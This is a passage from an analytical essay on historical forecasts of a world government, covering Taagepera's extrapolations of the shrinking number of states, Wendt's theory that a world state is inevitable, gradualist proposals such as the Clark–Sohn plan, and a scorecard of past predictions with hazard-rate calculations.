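The American sociologist Hornell Hart suggested in 1931 and 1945 that the areas of successive record-breaking land empires follow a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then faster, and flattens out as it approaches a ceiling. Taagepera (1978), in *Size and Duration of Empires*, credited Hart with the idea and tested it on more data. He used historical atlases to measure the areas of the world's three largest empires at intervals from 3000 BC onwards, and took the area of the Earth's dry land as the ceiling. He concluded that a world state was "still many centuries away".

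An exponential curve can give an exact date for a world state, whereas a logistic curve only approaches its ceiling. In 1973, Louis Marano assumed that the area of the largest empire grows by a constant percentage each year, even as land runs out, and his curve fills the Earth around 3500. Carneiro extrapolated the number of political units instead. According to the sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn (1990), in *World State Formation*, Carneiro extended the trend of the past two thousand years and predicted in 1978 that a world state would most probably come by about 2300, and almost certainly within the next thousand years. By 2005 he was more cautious, and told an interviewer that a world state, if it came at all, would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

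Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, went back much further. They used data on 289 archaeological cultures and found that political integration had increased along a quadratic curve over the past 12,000 years. They concluded that a world state is likely to appear by AD 5000. In their subtitle, "An Exercise in Archaeomancy", they jokingly compared the method to fortune-telling.

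### The effective number of states

A simple count gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. In his 1997 article, Taagepera used the effective number of states, a measure that political scientists had developed for counting parties:

N = 1/Σp²,

where p is each state's share of the world's land or of its people. Squaring the shares makes large states count for more. Suppose three states have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The squares are 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.375, so N is about 2.7. Three equal states would give exactly 3, and a single world state would give 1. The measure is convenient for ancient history because small states hardly affect it, and historians often know very little about them.

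By area, the effective number may have been as high as a million before the first states formed. This is a rough guess, based on groups of about ten people who each controlled 100 square kilometres. It fell to about 30 under the Mongols and reached its lowest point, 9, in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest. The curve that Taagepera fitted to the whole series is

N = 1300e^(−0.0019t),

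where t is the year AD. Setting N to 1 gives t = ln(1300)/0.0019, or about 3770, which he rounds to 3800. The same calculation for population uses the curve 31e^(−0.0008t) and gives about 4300. But a state that held all the land would also hold all the people, so the two numbers ought to reach 1 in the same year. Taagepera therefore tried a pair of curves close to the first two, in which the population number is always the square root of the area number. They meet at 1 in the year 3982.

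Taagepera returned to the problem in a 2024 book with the political scientist Miroslav Nemčok. In the chapter *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, they project a single state around 3700 by area and 5000 by population. In another, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, they instead extend the growing share of the largest state, which gives later dates. They warn in both chapters that projections are not predictions.

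In the table, the details for Naroll and Marano come from Taagepera's 1997 article and those for Carneiro's 1978 forecast from Chase-Dunn.

| Forecast | Data | Curve or assumption | Date of a single state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart, 1931 and 1945 | Areas of record-breaking land empires | Logistic | None given by Taagepera |
| Naroll, 1967 | Historical empires | Some state always at least as large as the Soviet Union | 50% chance by 2200 |
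| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | Exponential growth | About 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number and size of independent units | Trend of the last 2,000 years continues | Most probably by about 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1978 | Areas of the three largest empires since 3000 BC | Roughly logistic | "Many centuries away" |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number over 5,000 years | Exponential decline | 3800 by area, 4300 by population, 3982 jointly |
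| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration in 289 archaeological cultures | Quadratic | Likely by 5000 |
| Carneiro, 2005 | Number of independent units since 1500 BC | Decline continues, no curve given | Hundreds or thousands of years |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number over 5,000 years | Exponential decline | 3700 by area, 5000 by population, 4600 when combined with the largest-state estimates |
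| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Largest state's share of land and people | Exponential growth | 4400 by area, 5300 by population, about 5000 combined |

### How easily the date moves

The dates in the table range from 2200 to 5300, and a little arithmetic shows why. If there are N₀ states in year t₀ and their number halves every h years, one state remains in the year

t₀ + h × log₂N₀.

In 1995 the effective number of states by area was 24, so it would have to halve about 4.6 times to reach one. At the rate of Taagepera's area curve, each halving takes about 365 years, and only one state would remain by around 3670. At the rate of his population curve, each halving takes about 866 years, which moves the date to around 5970, 2,300 years later from the same starting point.

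The rate also depends on which stretch of history one uses. The effective number fell from close to 1,000 in the late twelfth century to 9 in 1925, halving about every 108 years. Extrapolating from 1925 at that rate gives a single state around 2270, which is close to Naroll's and Carneiro's dates. But by 1995 the number had risen to 24, and a curve fitted to the 1925 and 1995 figures never reaches 1.

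Taagepera avoided picking a convenient period by using all five thousand years of data, and he acknowledged that the data follow the curve only loosely. The effective number of states has been up to ten times higher or lower than the fitted value. The lower edge of this band reaches 1 around the year 2600, so he thought it highly unlikely that a world state would appear before then, even briefly. By the same arithmetic, the upper edge reaches 1 in about the year 5000.

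Mistakes in the old maps matter less. *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), a post on the history blog Book and Sword, objects to Taagepera's entry for the Median empire of about 600 BC, which he put at 3 million square kilometres. Historians know for sure only that the Medes held an area in the Zagros Mountains of western Iran and could bully their neighbours. A later correction on the blog reports that the areas of most of the disputed empires change by about half depending on who measures them. An error of that size is small next to a fall from a million to 24. Leaving out the Median empire would also change little, because the larger Persian empire followed within a century.

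### The growing number of states since 1945

The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has had 193 since South Sudan joined in 2011. In 1967 Toynbee counted 125 states. UN membership exaggerates the increase somewhat, because several countries that existed in 1945, including Italy, Japan and Switzerland, joined later. But most of the growth came from new states. In 1960 alone the UN admitted 17 new members, all of them in Africa except Cyprus.

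Most of the new states came from the European colonial empires. These empires had been fairly cheap to run, with few officials and soldiers, as long as most of their subjects did not organise against them. Nationalist movements made them expensive by teaching that a people should govern itself and by organising strikes, boycotts and, in some places, guerrilla wars. Britain, deep in debt after the Second World War, left India in 1947. France fought for more than seven years to keep Algeria and left in 1962. By Taagepera's figures, territory under French rule shrank from 10.6 million square kilometres in 1955 to 0.7 million in 1962.

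Nationalism helped to unite Germany and Italy in the nineteenth century, whose inhabitants could think of themselves as one people under too many rulers. But it divides empires of many peoples, and a world government would contain every people. The Soviet Union split into fifteen countries in 1991, largely along the boundaries of republics it had named after nationalities. Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up soon afterwards. A few states merged, such as Tanganyika with Zanzibar in 1964 and the two Germanys in 1990, but far too few to make up for the separations. Egypt and Syria united in 1958 and parted three years later. The independent researcher Marc Widdowson, in *Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution*, notes that many modern countries celebrate an independence day, a sign that they arose by splitting from something larger.

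Small countries also found it easier to survive. After 1945 governments rarely recognised conquests, and when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out. The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore argued in *The Size of Nations* (2003) that free trade removes one of the main advantages of size, a large domestic market, because firms in small countries can sell abroad. In *Anticipations*, Wells had drawn the opposite conclusion from the worldwide market.

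### What the weighted measures miss

The effective number rose after 1945, but much less than the simple count, because it gives small states so little weight. If a country with 2% of the world's land splits into ten equal parts, there are nine more states, but the effective number rises only from 24 to about 24.2. When the Soviet Union broke up, the world gained fourteen states and the effective number rose from 19 to 24. Almost all of that increase came from Russia being smaller than the Soviet Union.

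The change looks even smaller on a logarithmic graph of five thousand years, where Taagepera observes that decolonisation since the 1940s produced "only a small upward kink". The description is fair in that large territories still mostly belong to large states. But it leaves out the fact that matters most to anyone hoping for a world government by consent, that 193 governments now have to agree instead of a few dozen.

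The population figures are stronger evidence against the forecast. The effective number of states by population fell to roughly 5 by about AD 100 and has shown no lasting decline since. It was about 5 again after 1800, then rose to 15 by 1995. For that year, Taagepera's fitted curve gives about 6. His rule that the population number is about the square root of the area number, which was 24, gives 4.9.

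The number stopped falling largely because of China. In 1800 a united China had 37% of the world's people, which alone kept the effective number below about 7, however many states the rest of the world was divided into. By 1995 its share had fallen to 21%, because other populations had grown faster, and that limit had risen to about 23. The number can therefore rise or fall by a large factor because of birth rates, with no state conquering, joining or leaving another, which makes it a strange basis for predicting political union.

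### Is a century only noise?

Defenders of the long trend reply that seventy or eighty years is too short a period to count against it. Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues, in *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, write that decolonisation and the formation of nation-states have "somewhat masked" the movement towards larger units. In their view, big states normally rise and fall around a typical size, but occasionally one grows far beyond it and sets a new standard. They also point out that the leading power has become larger over time, from the Dutch Republic to Britain to the United States, and that international organisations have multiplied.

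Taagepera compares a single empire to one day's weather within a climate. He notes that six of the fifteen largest states in history still exist: Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia. Even if Russia lost its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, and Tibet and Kashmir became independent, the effective number of states by area would stay below 30, and the world would still be far less divided than it was in 1500.

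The defenders are right about area, because a rise from 9 to 24 is well within a band that allows for tenfold errors. Their argument is weaker for population, where the decline stopped about nineteen centuries ago, more than a third of the way back to the first states. The list of leading powers is also a poor substitute for a trend in government. The United States is larger than the Dutch Republic was, but it doesn't govern the other states, just as Rome didn't govern Parthia.

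If a seventy-year reversal is no evidence against the trend, then the trend is also of little use for predicting any particular seventy years. Taagepera and Nemčok accept this. They write that the number and size of states have often changed thoroughly within only a hundred years, and that even if the long trends hold, the immediate future is "wide open".

### A trend without a cause

Extending a curve makes sense if whatever produced it will keep working the same way. Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead because they know what moves the Moon. Taagepera's reason for choosing an exponential curve was much weaker. He had no theory of whether the rate of decline should rise or fall, so he assumed it was constant. He admitted that the mechanism still had to be worked out, and that until then all extrapolations were highly speculative.

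None of the proposed mechanisms gives a reason to expect the number of states to fall at a constant rate for another two thousand years. In Widdowson's sketch of a theory, a growing population splits into more political units while there is empty land. When the land is full, the units fight over resources and eventually merge, because a larger unit can settle disputes and support more people on the same land. If population growth is the cause, it may not last long enough. In 2024 the UN projected that the world's population would peak in the 2080s, many centuries before any of Taagepera's dates.

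Past empires also had a source of growth that is now almost used up. Taagepera observes that many of them set size records by claiming desert, steppe or tundra where few people lived. The Mongols, Russia and Britain all did this. States have since divided up all such land outside Antarctica, so any state that sets a new record will have to take territory from another state or merge with one, which is much harder, especially when the other state has nuclear weapons.

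Chase-Dunn also objects to smooth curves, because he thinks empires grew in great jumps between long periods of rise and fall. He thinks new techniques of power and economic growth caused the jumps. The clearest jump came between 650 and 500 BC. The effective number by area had never been below 8,000 before then, and it was around 600 by the height of the Persian empire. Taagepera attributes the change to better ways of governing at a distance. The Persian kings had relay stations for their messengers and learned to give provincial governors real power without letting them become independent.

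At the average rate of Taagepera's curve, a fall from 8,000 to 600 states would take nearly 1,400 years, but it took about 150. A forecast made in 700 BC by extending the earlier trend would have been wrong by more than a millennium. The curves therefore can't support a date for world government, or rule out an early one if somebody finds a new way to govern at a distance. Taagepera and Nemčok go a little too far when they say that, if the past is any guide, a single world state is highly unlikely much before 3000.

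Toynbee and Szilard expected a world state by 2000, but the record shows that this would have required another jump. In 1978 Taagepera called a world state in the near future "an unlikely quantum jump". Radio and aircraft improved on the telegraph and the steamship at least as much as the Persian relay stations improved on what came before. Yet the effective number of states rose during the century in which people adopted radio and aircraft. Faster communication may have made larger states possible, but it was not enough to produce them.

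A world state might also be short-lived. The 78 large states in Taagepera's data that have run their full course spent a median of 130 years at more than half their greatest size, and he found no sign that this period has lengthened in five thousand years. The political scientist David Wilkinson, whose work Chase-Dunn summarises, counted 23 empires that had conquered every significant rival in their part of the world, and they lasted about 200 years on average. A state covering the whole Earth might last longer because it would have no foreign enemies, but most of these empires fell even though they had no serious rivals left.

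## Gradual growth from international institutions: Clark and Sohn, Talbott and Wendt

Between 1945 and 2000, while empires were breaking up into new states, governments set up international organisations faster than ever before. Some writers expected a world government to grow gradually out of these organisations, without war or conquest.

The process would start with a problem that no government can handle alone, such as epidemics or radio interference. Governments set up an office to deal with only that problem. To do this well, the office needs reports from its members, then common rules, then a way to settle disputes about the rules, and finally penalties. Governments agree to each addition because it is small and they already depend on the office. Other problems lead to other offices, until together they make so many binding decisions that they amount to a world government, though nobody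 voted to create one.

The Romanian-born scholar David Mitrany described the early steps in a 1943 pamphlet, *A Working Peace System*, but he did not forecast a world state. In 1958 the American political scientist Ernst Haas, who had studied the pooling of coal and steel in western Europe, called the pressure to add more powers "spillover". By 1975 he was calling theories of this kind obsolete.

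This route is attractive because no country has to consent to a world government all at once. The last step is difficult because a world government must be able to enforce its decisions against its strongest members, and it isn't obvious how a health office or a trade court would ever acquire that power.

### The Clark–Sohn plan

Grenville Clark was a Wall Street lawyer who, according to Global Governance Forum's *Grenville Clark*, advised most American presidents from Theodore Roosevelt to Franklin Roosevelt. In 1958 he and Louis Sohn, a Harvard professor of international law, published *World Peace through World Law*, a detailed set of amendments to the UN Charter. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* calls their plan minimalist because it dealt only with war. But it would also have made the Charter easier to amend, so that the new authority's powers could grow later.

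Even the minimum required major changes. The peoples of the world would elect the General Assembly. An Executive Council without a veto would replace the Security Council. All national armed forces would disappear in stages over ten years, leaving a World Peace Force as the only armed body. World courts would try individuals, including heads of government, for breaking the disarmament laws. A World Equity Tribunal of 15 people would recommend solutions to political disputes that judges could not settle, and a recommendation would become binding if four-fifths of the Assembly accepted it.

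The ten years were a schedule for carrying out the plan, not a forecast of when it would happen. But Clark and Sohn believed that states would accept a practical route to peace if somebody offered one. For a short time this looked possible. In September 1961 the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin agreed on a statement of principles for general and complete disarmament, which included a UN peace force and an inspection body free of any veto. World BEYOND War's *World Peace Through Law* reports that the General Assembly passed the statement that December, but governments never put it into effect.

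Baratta thinks the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War made people forget the agreement. But the two sides had disagreed about inspection from the first day. McCloy wanted inspectors to check the weapons each country kept as well as those it destroyed. Zorin refused because he thought this would legalise espionage. The Baruch Plan had faced much the same problem fifteen years earlier.

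The Clark–Sohn plan also faced a legal obstacle. An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each would have had to agree to give up its veto. The UN has amended the Charter only to enlarge two of its councils and adjust the voting rules to match.

### Asimov's forecast for 2019 and Talbott's bet

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov made a much more modest prediction. According to the World Economic Forum's *In 1983, Isaac Asimov predicted the world of 2019* (2019), the *Toronto Star* asked him in 1983 what the world would look like in 2019. He assumed that there would be no nuclear war and that nations would have to cooperate to survive. ThePrint quotes him as writing that "it may well be" that they would get along well enough to live under "the faint semblance of a world government by cooperation", even if nobody admitted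 that it existed.

NPR's *What Asimov Predicted For 2019* (2018) counted this among his misses. That seems right, mainly because he expected nations to be getting along. In 2019 the United States and China were fighting a trade war, and the United States withdrew from a treaty with Russia that had banned a class of nuclear missiles. A defender could still call the UN's agencies a faint semblance of government, which is hard to refute because Asimov added that nobody might admit it. He also wrote only "may well be", so one miss is weak evidence against him.

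Strobe Talbott, an American journalist who later became deputy secretary of state, made a bolder prediction in a July 1992 essay in Time. He bet that within a hundred years nationhood as we know it would be obsolete and "all states will recognize a single, global authority". He joked that the long deadline gave the world time for setbacks and meant he would be out of the betting game if he lost. The bet runs until 2092, and about a third of that time has passed.

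Talbott's evidence was that governments had already given up parts of their sovereignty. The International Monetary Fund could virtually dictate how much a government taxed its citizens, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade regulated import duties. He called such bodies the "protoministries" of a united world. Even the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted, through their arms treaties, that each had a legitimate say in the other's nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union had just broken up and Yugoslavia was at war, but he thought these might be the end of old empires rather than a sign of the future. He expected power to move down to regions as well as up to global bodies, which would still allow a world federation.

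Talbott's examples are weaker than they look. The IMF can dictate terms to a government that needs a loan, but it has little power over one that doesn't, and the United States has enough votes to block its most important decisions. The tariff agreement held members to ceilings that they had negotiated themselves, and at the time the loser of a dispute could block the ruling. In April 1991 the Security Council passed a resolution that condemned the repression in Iraq and demanded access for aid workers. The United States, Britain and France sent troops to help the Kurds in northern Iraq on their own reading of that resolution, although Talbott wrote that the Council had authorised them. In all these cases the strong states kept the powers that would have let the institution govern them.

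### Wendt's theory of an inevitable world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt made the fullest argument for gradual unification. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, called him perhaps America's most influential theorist of international relations. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within "100–200(?) years", but added that his argument did not depend on the date.

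Wendt defines a state as having a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. A world state would therefore need three things that do not yet exist: a world in which states no longer expect to attack one another, a rule that all members defend any member under attack, and an authority whose decisions about the use of force bind everyone. It would be a world federation and would not need a single army or leader. Countries could keep their own troops, as long as they used them only with collective authorisation, and could keep control of their own schools, taxes and culture.

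Wendt's explanation is teleological, meaning that it explains a process by the end towards which it tends, though he does not claim that the future causes the present. A puppy, for example, does not try to become a dog, but it will become one unless illness or an accident prevents it. He argues that a world of separate armed states is unstable because it keeps producing problems that its members can solve only by binding themselves more tightly together, and that this process stops only when they have formed a world state.

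Two forces drive it. The first is military competition. States that fear each other keep looking for better weapons, which makes war more destructive. Unlike many writers of the 1940s, Wendt sees that this is not enough, because deterrence lets states avoid war without uniting. He also notes that the usual argument for government, from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, gives people a reason to obey an existing state but does not show how they could trust one another enough to create one.

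The second force is meant to fill this gap. Following the philosopher Hegel, Wendt holds that people want recognition as well as safety. They want others to treat them as subjects with rights, as individuals and as members of a group, and they will sometimes die for it. In his view, those who do not get recognition eventually resist, so unequal arrangements are hard to maintain. They also leave those at the top unsatisfied, because forced respect is worth little. Wendt thinks that when two groups recognise each other as equals, they gradually begin to see themselves as part of a larger "we".

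He then goes through five stages, each less unstable than the one before:

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does or doesn't last, according to Wendt |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, since all are enemies | Conquered peoples rebel, and equal rivals wear each other out |
| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, although limited war is still legitimate | War becomes costlier, and citizens do not want to die in it |
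| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim if one state turns aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Members can still leave, rearm and withdraw their recognition |
| World state | A common authority over organised violence | It lasts, because everybody's recognition is now enforceable |

States may skip some of the stages or return to earlier ones, but Wendt says that advances will eventually outweigh any setbacks. Conquest would not end the process either. If the Axis had won the Second World War and ruled the world, he argues, either the conquered peoples would have broken away or their rulers would have had to recognise them as equals, and that recognition would have produced a stable world state.

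Wendt also tries to answer Niebuhr's and Russell's worry that a world government would have no outside enemy to hold it together. He thinks it could define itself against its own past, as modern Germany partly defines itself against the Nazi state. The example shows that rejecting a past can support an identity, but Germans already had a common language and a state when they began doing so.

The last step is the hardest, because the great powers have the most to lose. Wendt (2003) argues that small states and groups will acquire more destructive weapons, and that smaller powers may federate into new rivals, until even the United States finds it safer to accept a common law. This could happen, but a great power that feels threatened can also arm itself or look for allies. In a talk at Hiram College, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) conceded that nobody can force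 the United States to join, and relied more on a moral argument. Each of about 190 states claims the right to kill foreigners if it thinks its security requires it, and the foreigners have no say. Wendt thinks people who believe in equal rights at home cannot defend this forever, and that Americans would eventually choose their liberal principles over their independence.

In 2015 Wendt still gave the process "100 or 200 years", which moved the window twelve years later than in his 2003 forecast. It is a rough guess, and he never claimed it was precise. Counting from 2003, the earliest date would be 2103, so the forecast is still open, and nobody now alive is likely to see the end of the window.

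### Objections to Wendt

The main published objection came from the political scientist Vaughn Shannon, in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005). Wendt was a founder of constructivism, the school that holds that relations between states depend on shared ideas, which people can change. Shannon argued that Wendt's theory relies on human choice, since people must struggle for recognition and change how they see foreigners, but neglects it by holding that their choices cannot change where history ends up. For a constructivist, Shannon wrote, history may move forwards or backwards, and a world state is possible but not inevitable.

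In his reply to Shannon (2005), Wendt said that thinking about the end state makes people more aware of how their daily actions contribute to it, or fail to. He said it also gives them hope and the belief that groups as well as individuals can decide their own fate. These may be good reasons to think about a world state, but they don't show that one is inevitable. If people's actions can fail to contribute to it, and groups can decide their own fate, then presumably groups could decide to remain separate. Wendt could answer that they are free to do so at any given time, but that the result would not be stable. The disagreement would then be about whether a world of separate states can be permanently stable.

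*The Paradox of Path Dependence*, published by E-International Relations, also argues against teleology as a method for studying political institutions, because institutions are path dependent. Early choices limit later ones, since people build on what exists and make it harder to change. For example, the victors of 1945 agreed on the UN veto in the particular conditions of that year, and its holders can now use it to block its repeal. If early accidents can fix the course of institutions for generations, similar pressures could lead to quite different ends.

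Wendt's theory is also hard to test. Biologists know what puppies become because they have watched many of them grow, but there is only one world, and Wendt admits that we cannot observe its final state in advance. He cites the long fall in the number of states as evidence for his theory, but says the rise since 1945 supports it too, because newly independent peoples were struggling for recognition and could join a larger union only after getting it. That may be true, but it means he would count either trend as support. It is also possible that most peoples wanted a state of their own and were satisfied once they had one that others recognised.

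Wendt's definition at least makes clear what would count as success. Under a looser definition, the forecast could already be true. Shaw (2015), in *Global State Formation in the 21st Century*, describes the American-led group of Western states, with the international institutions it largely dominates, as an incipient "global state", though a highly contradictory one. But this group has no authority over China or Russia, so it is not a world government in the sense used here.

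### Which powers governments gave up

The European Union is the best case for gradual growth. Since 1951 its members have given it power over trade and competition, accepted that its law overrides theirs, and in most cases adopted a common currency. Wendt wrote that a completed EU extended to the whole globe would be a world state. But in 2015 he acknowledged that members had given up the least power over defence. Six governments signed a treaty for a European army in 1952, but the French parliament refused to ratify it in 1954. West Germany joined NATO the next year, which met the need for German troops against the Soviet Union and left every army under its own government.

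Members can also leave. In Gizmodo's *When will we finally have a world government?*, the sociologist James Hughes called European unification messy but "inexorable", and said that the case for closer union prevailed whenever Europe seemed ready to unravel. Britain voted to leave the EU a few years later and left in 2020. No other member has followed, and the EU has begun to pay for weapons since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Hughes may still be right about the rest of Europe. The article predicted "some manner of global governance" in the second half of this century, but some already exists, so the prediction is too vague to test.

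The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the body that Talbott had called a protoministry. After 1995 the loser of a dispute could no longer block a ruling, and an Appellate Body heard appeals. This gave an international institution more power, as gradualists expect. But the WTO cannot force a government to comply with a ruling. It can only allow the winner to retaliate with tariffs. American governments came to think that the appeal judges were exceeding their authority, so from 2017 the United States blocked new appointments. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has lacked the three members it needs to hear a case, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

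The UN has gained members and agencies, but little control over force. Its Charter provides for governments to make troops available to the Security Council by special agreement, but no government has ever concluded such an agreement. In 2015 Wendt wrote that governments increasingly asked the Council to approve wars, as in the Gulf War and Libya, and he saw this as the start of a collective authority over violence. He mentioned Kosovo and Iraq as exceptions. When Russia invaded Ukraine, it vetoed the Council resolution against the invasion.

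### The non-proliferation treaty as a substitute

A partial institution may be a step towards world government, or it may make world government less necessary. The clearest case is the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, which addressed the danger of nuclear war that had led Einstein and Russell to support world government. Nearly every country has joined. Members without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build the most powerful weapon there is, and they must let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material.

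States kept nearly all their other powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 kept their arsenals and promised only to negotiate about disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. Inspectors can report a violation, but they can't arrest anybody or close a plant. The Security Council, where the same five countries have a veto, decides how to respond. A member may leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in October 2006. Israel and the United States acted on their own authority when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

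Still, the treaty seems to have helped. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. American protection of countries such as Japan and West Germany also accounts for some of the difference, as does the cost of a weapons programme.

A made-up example shows how such a treaty can weaken the case for a world government. Suppose a government rates the danger from uncontrolled nuclear weapons at 10 and the loss of its independence at 8, and believes that a world government would remove the whole danger. If this were the only way to reduce the danger, it would join, for a net gain of 2. Now suppose a treaty would remove half the danger and take away only 1 unit of independence. The government would sign, for a net gain of 4. Joining a world government would then remove the remaining 5 units of danger but take away another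 7 units of independence, so the government would not join.

A gradualist would reply that the 7 can shrink. As governments get used to inspectors and to one another, they may fear a common authority less, and if it fell below 5 they would take the next step. Something like this happened with trade and money in western Europe, but it has not happened with nuclear weapons. Inspectors gained wider access in the 1990s, after Iraq turned out to have hidden a weapons programme from them, but no government with a large arsenal has offered to put it under a common authority. Talbott thought Cold War arms treaties had set a useful precedent for sharing control, but Baratta notes that the ones Gorbachev negotiated are now defunct.

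## How the forecasts scored and which errors they shared

Five of the forecasts of world government had deadlines that have passed, and all five failed. In the table, a forecast counts as conditional if it named an alternative to world government, such as the end of civilisation, or assumed there would be no nuclear war.

| Forecaster | Year | Mechanism | Deadline | Conditional? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
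| Wells | 1901 | Faster transport | None for the world state | No | Too vague to score |
| Szilard | 1947 | Fear of the bomb, or a third world war | 2000 | No | Failed |
| Burnham | 1947 | Conquest | 1957, for the deciding war | No | Failed |
| Einstein | 1947 | Agreement or conquest | "In time" | No | Too vague to score |
| Russell | 1950 | One government with all the major weapons | 2000 | Yes | Failed |
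| Toynbee | 1952 | One dominant power | 2002 | No | Failed |
| Russell | 1961 | Fear of the bomb | "Not long" | Yes | Too vague to score |
| Naroll | 1967 | Growth of empires | 50% chance by 2200 | No | Open |
| Carneiro | 1978 | Falling number of states | About 2300 | No | Open |
| Marano, Taagepera, Peregrine and others | 1973–2024 | Falling number or growing size of states | About 3500 or later | No | Open |
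| Asimov | 1983 | Cooperation | 2019 | Yes | Failed, though loosely worded |
| Talbott | 1992 | International institutions | 2092 | No | Open |
| Wendt | 2003 | Arms competition and the wish for recognition | 2103–2203 | No | Open |

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, examined old long-range forecasts and found that they were often too imprecise to assess easily. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody has kept the necessary figures. Forecasts of world government at least avoid this second problem, because we can tell whether a world government exists without statistics.

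### Need, emergency and hope

Asimov assumed there would be no nuclear war and thought nations had to cooperate to survive, so he expected them to be cooperating in 2019. This reasoning is valid if "had to" means that nations could not survive otherwise. But people usually call something necessary when it would make a disaster much less likely. Suppose the chance of nuclear war between 1983 and 2019 was 30% without a world government and 2% with one. Many people would call a world government necessary, even though the world would have a 70% chance of avoiding nuclear war without one.

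Needing a world government does not bring one about, because no party can create one alone. In the talks on the Baruch Plan, each side waited for the other to take the first risk.

Burnham wrongly assumed that a dangerous situation must end soon. He compared two atomic powers to a grenade with the pin pulled, which goes off within seconds, but nothing else in his argument implied a deadline. A rivalry can stay dangerous for decades, partly because the people in it fix whatever frightens them most. The one Burnham described lasted 44 years after his book appeared. In Korea, the two sides signed an armistice in July 1953 to stop the fighting until they could agree on a peace. They have never agreed on one, and their armies still face each other.

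Szilard may have been stating a hope as a prediction. He wrote that a world government by 2000 looked very likely in an article called "Calling for a Crusade". Campaigners have a reason to say that their cause will win, because people are more willing to join a winning side. It is hard to tell whether Szilard was forecasting or recruiting, and he may not have separated the two himself. One sign of recruiting is that someone is less hopeful in private than in public. In the autumn of 1945, Einstein was much gloomier in a letter to a friend than in his published interview.

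Official forecasters have also predicted what they hoped for. *What we got wrong*, a review of failed predictions by the European Union's Institute for Security Studies, quotes the 2012 report *Global Trends to 2030*. According to the report, the spread of human rights ideals was gradually making it illegitimate for states to use force in their own interest. Russia seized Crimea two years after the report came out. The reviewers call the prediction a future that the writers wished to see.

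### Russell's missing outcome

Russell's 1950 forecast failed because it allowed only for extinction, barbarism or world government, and the world instead remained divided into armed states, much as before. UnHerd asks whether anyone in 1950 could have failed to foresee that people might muddle through.

We can work out how dangerous the world would have had to be for Russell to be right to feel so sure. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate h stays constant, the chance that the event happens within t years is 1 − e^(−ht). Russell gave no probability, but his wording suggests at least 95%. For the fifty years to 2000 we then have

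1 − e^(−50h) = 0.95, so h = ln(20)/50 ≈ 0.06.

The three outcomes together would need a hazard rate averaging about 6% a year over the period. If the rate were constant, the chance that one of them had happened would have reached one half in 1961, when Russell published *Has Man a Future?*

None of Russell's three outcomes has happened in the 81 years since 1945. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of this is e^(−81h). It falls to 5% when h is ln(20)/81, or about 3.7% a year, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate. At Russell's rate of 6% a year, the chance would be less than 1%. Even at 3.7%, the chance of one of his outcomes within fifty years would be 84%, which would not have justified a forecast of 95%.

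Rates much lower than this upper bound fit the record better. At 1% a year, the chance of 81 quiet years is 44%, and at 0.1% it is 92%. But even 1% a year is alarming, because it adds up to 39% over fifty years and 95% over three hundred. In 1961 Russell warned, without setting a deadline, that scientific man would not long survive international anarchy. At a rate of 1% a year, he could be right if "not long" means a few centuries.

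Most people underestimate how much risks accumulate over time. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years with the probabilities given by the compounding formula. When forecasters gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years, their figures for 10 and 25 years were usually too low to match. Russell understood that a constant danger accumulates, but he assumed too high a rate.

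### What survivors can and cannot count

The 3.7% bound treats the three outcomes alike, but extinction differs from the others because it would leave nobody to record it. If a thousand planets like ours each had a 5% chance per year of losing their whole population, about 16 would still be inhabited after 81 years, and the historians on all 16 would report that no extinction had ever happened on their planet. If the risk were 0.1% a year, about 922 would still be inhabited, and their historians would report the same. The historians therefore could not tell from survival alone whether their planet's risk was high or low. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper.

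Philosophers disagree about how much evidence our survival provides about the risk of extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty expert marksmen and finds himself alive after they fire. He could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, our survival may be some evidence that the risk was low. But 81 years without extinction is probably weaker evidence of low risk than 81 years without a flood, because we could have lived to observe a flood.

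This problem does not affect world government, because people living under one could see it and write about it. Its absence therefore counts fully as evidence, and the bound of 3.7% a year still holds. Starting the count in 1901, the year of *Anticipations*, would lower the bound to 2.4%. A return to barbarism is an intermediate case, because it would leave fewer people, with less time for history, but some of them would know what had happened.

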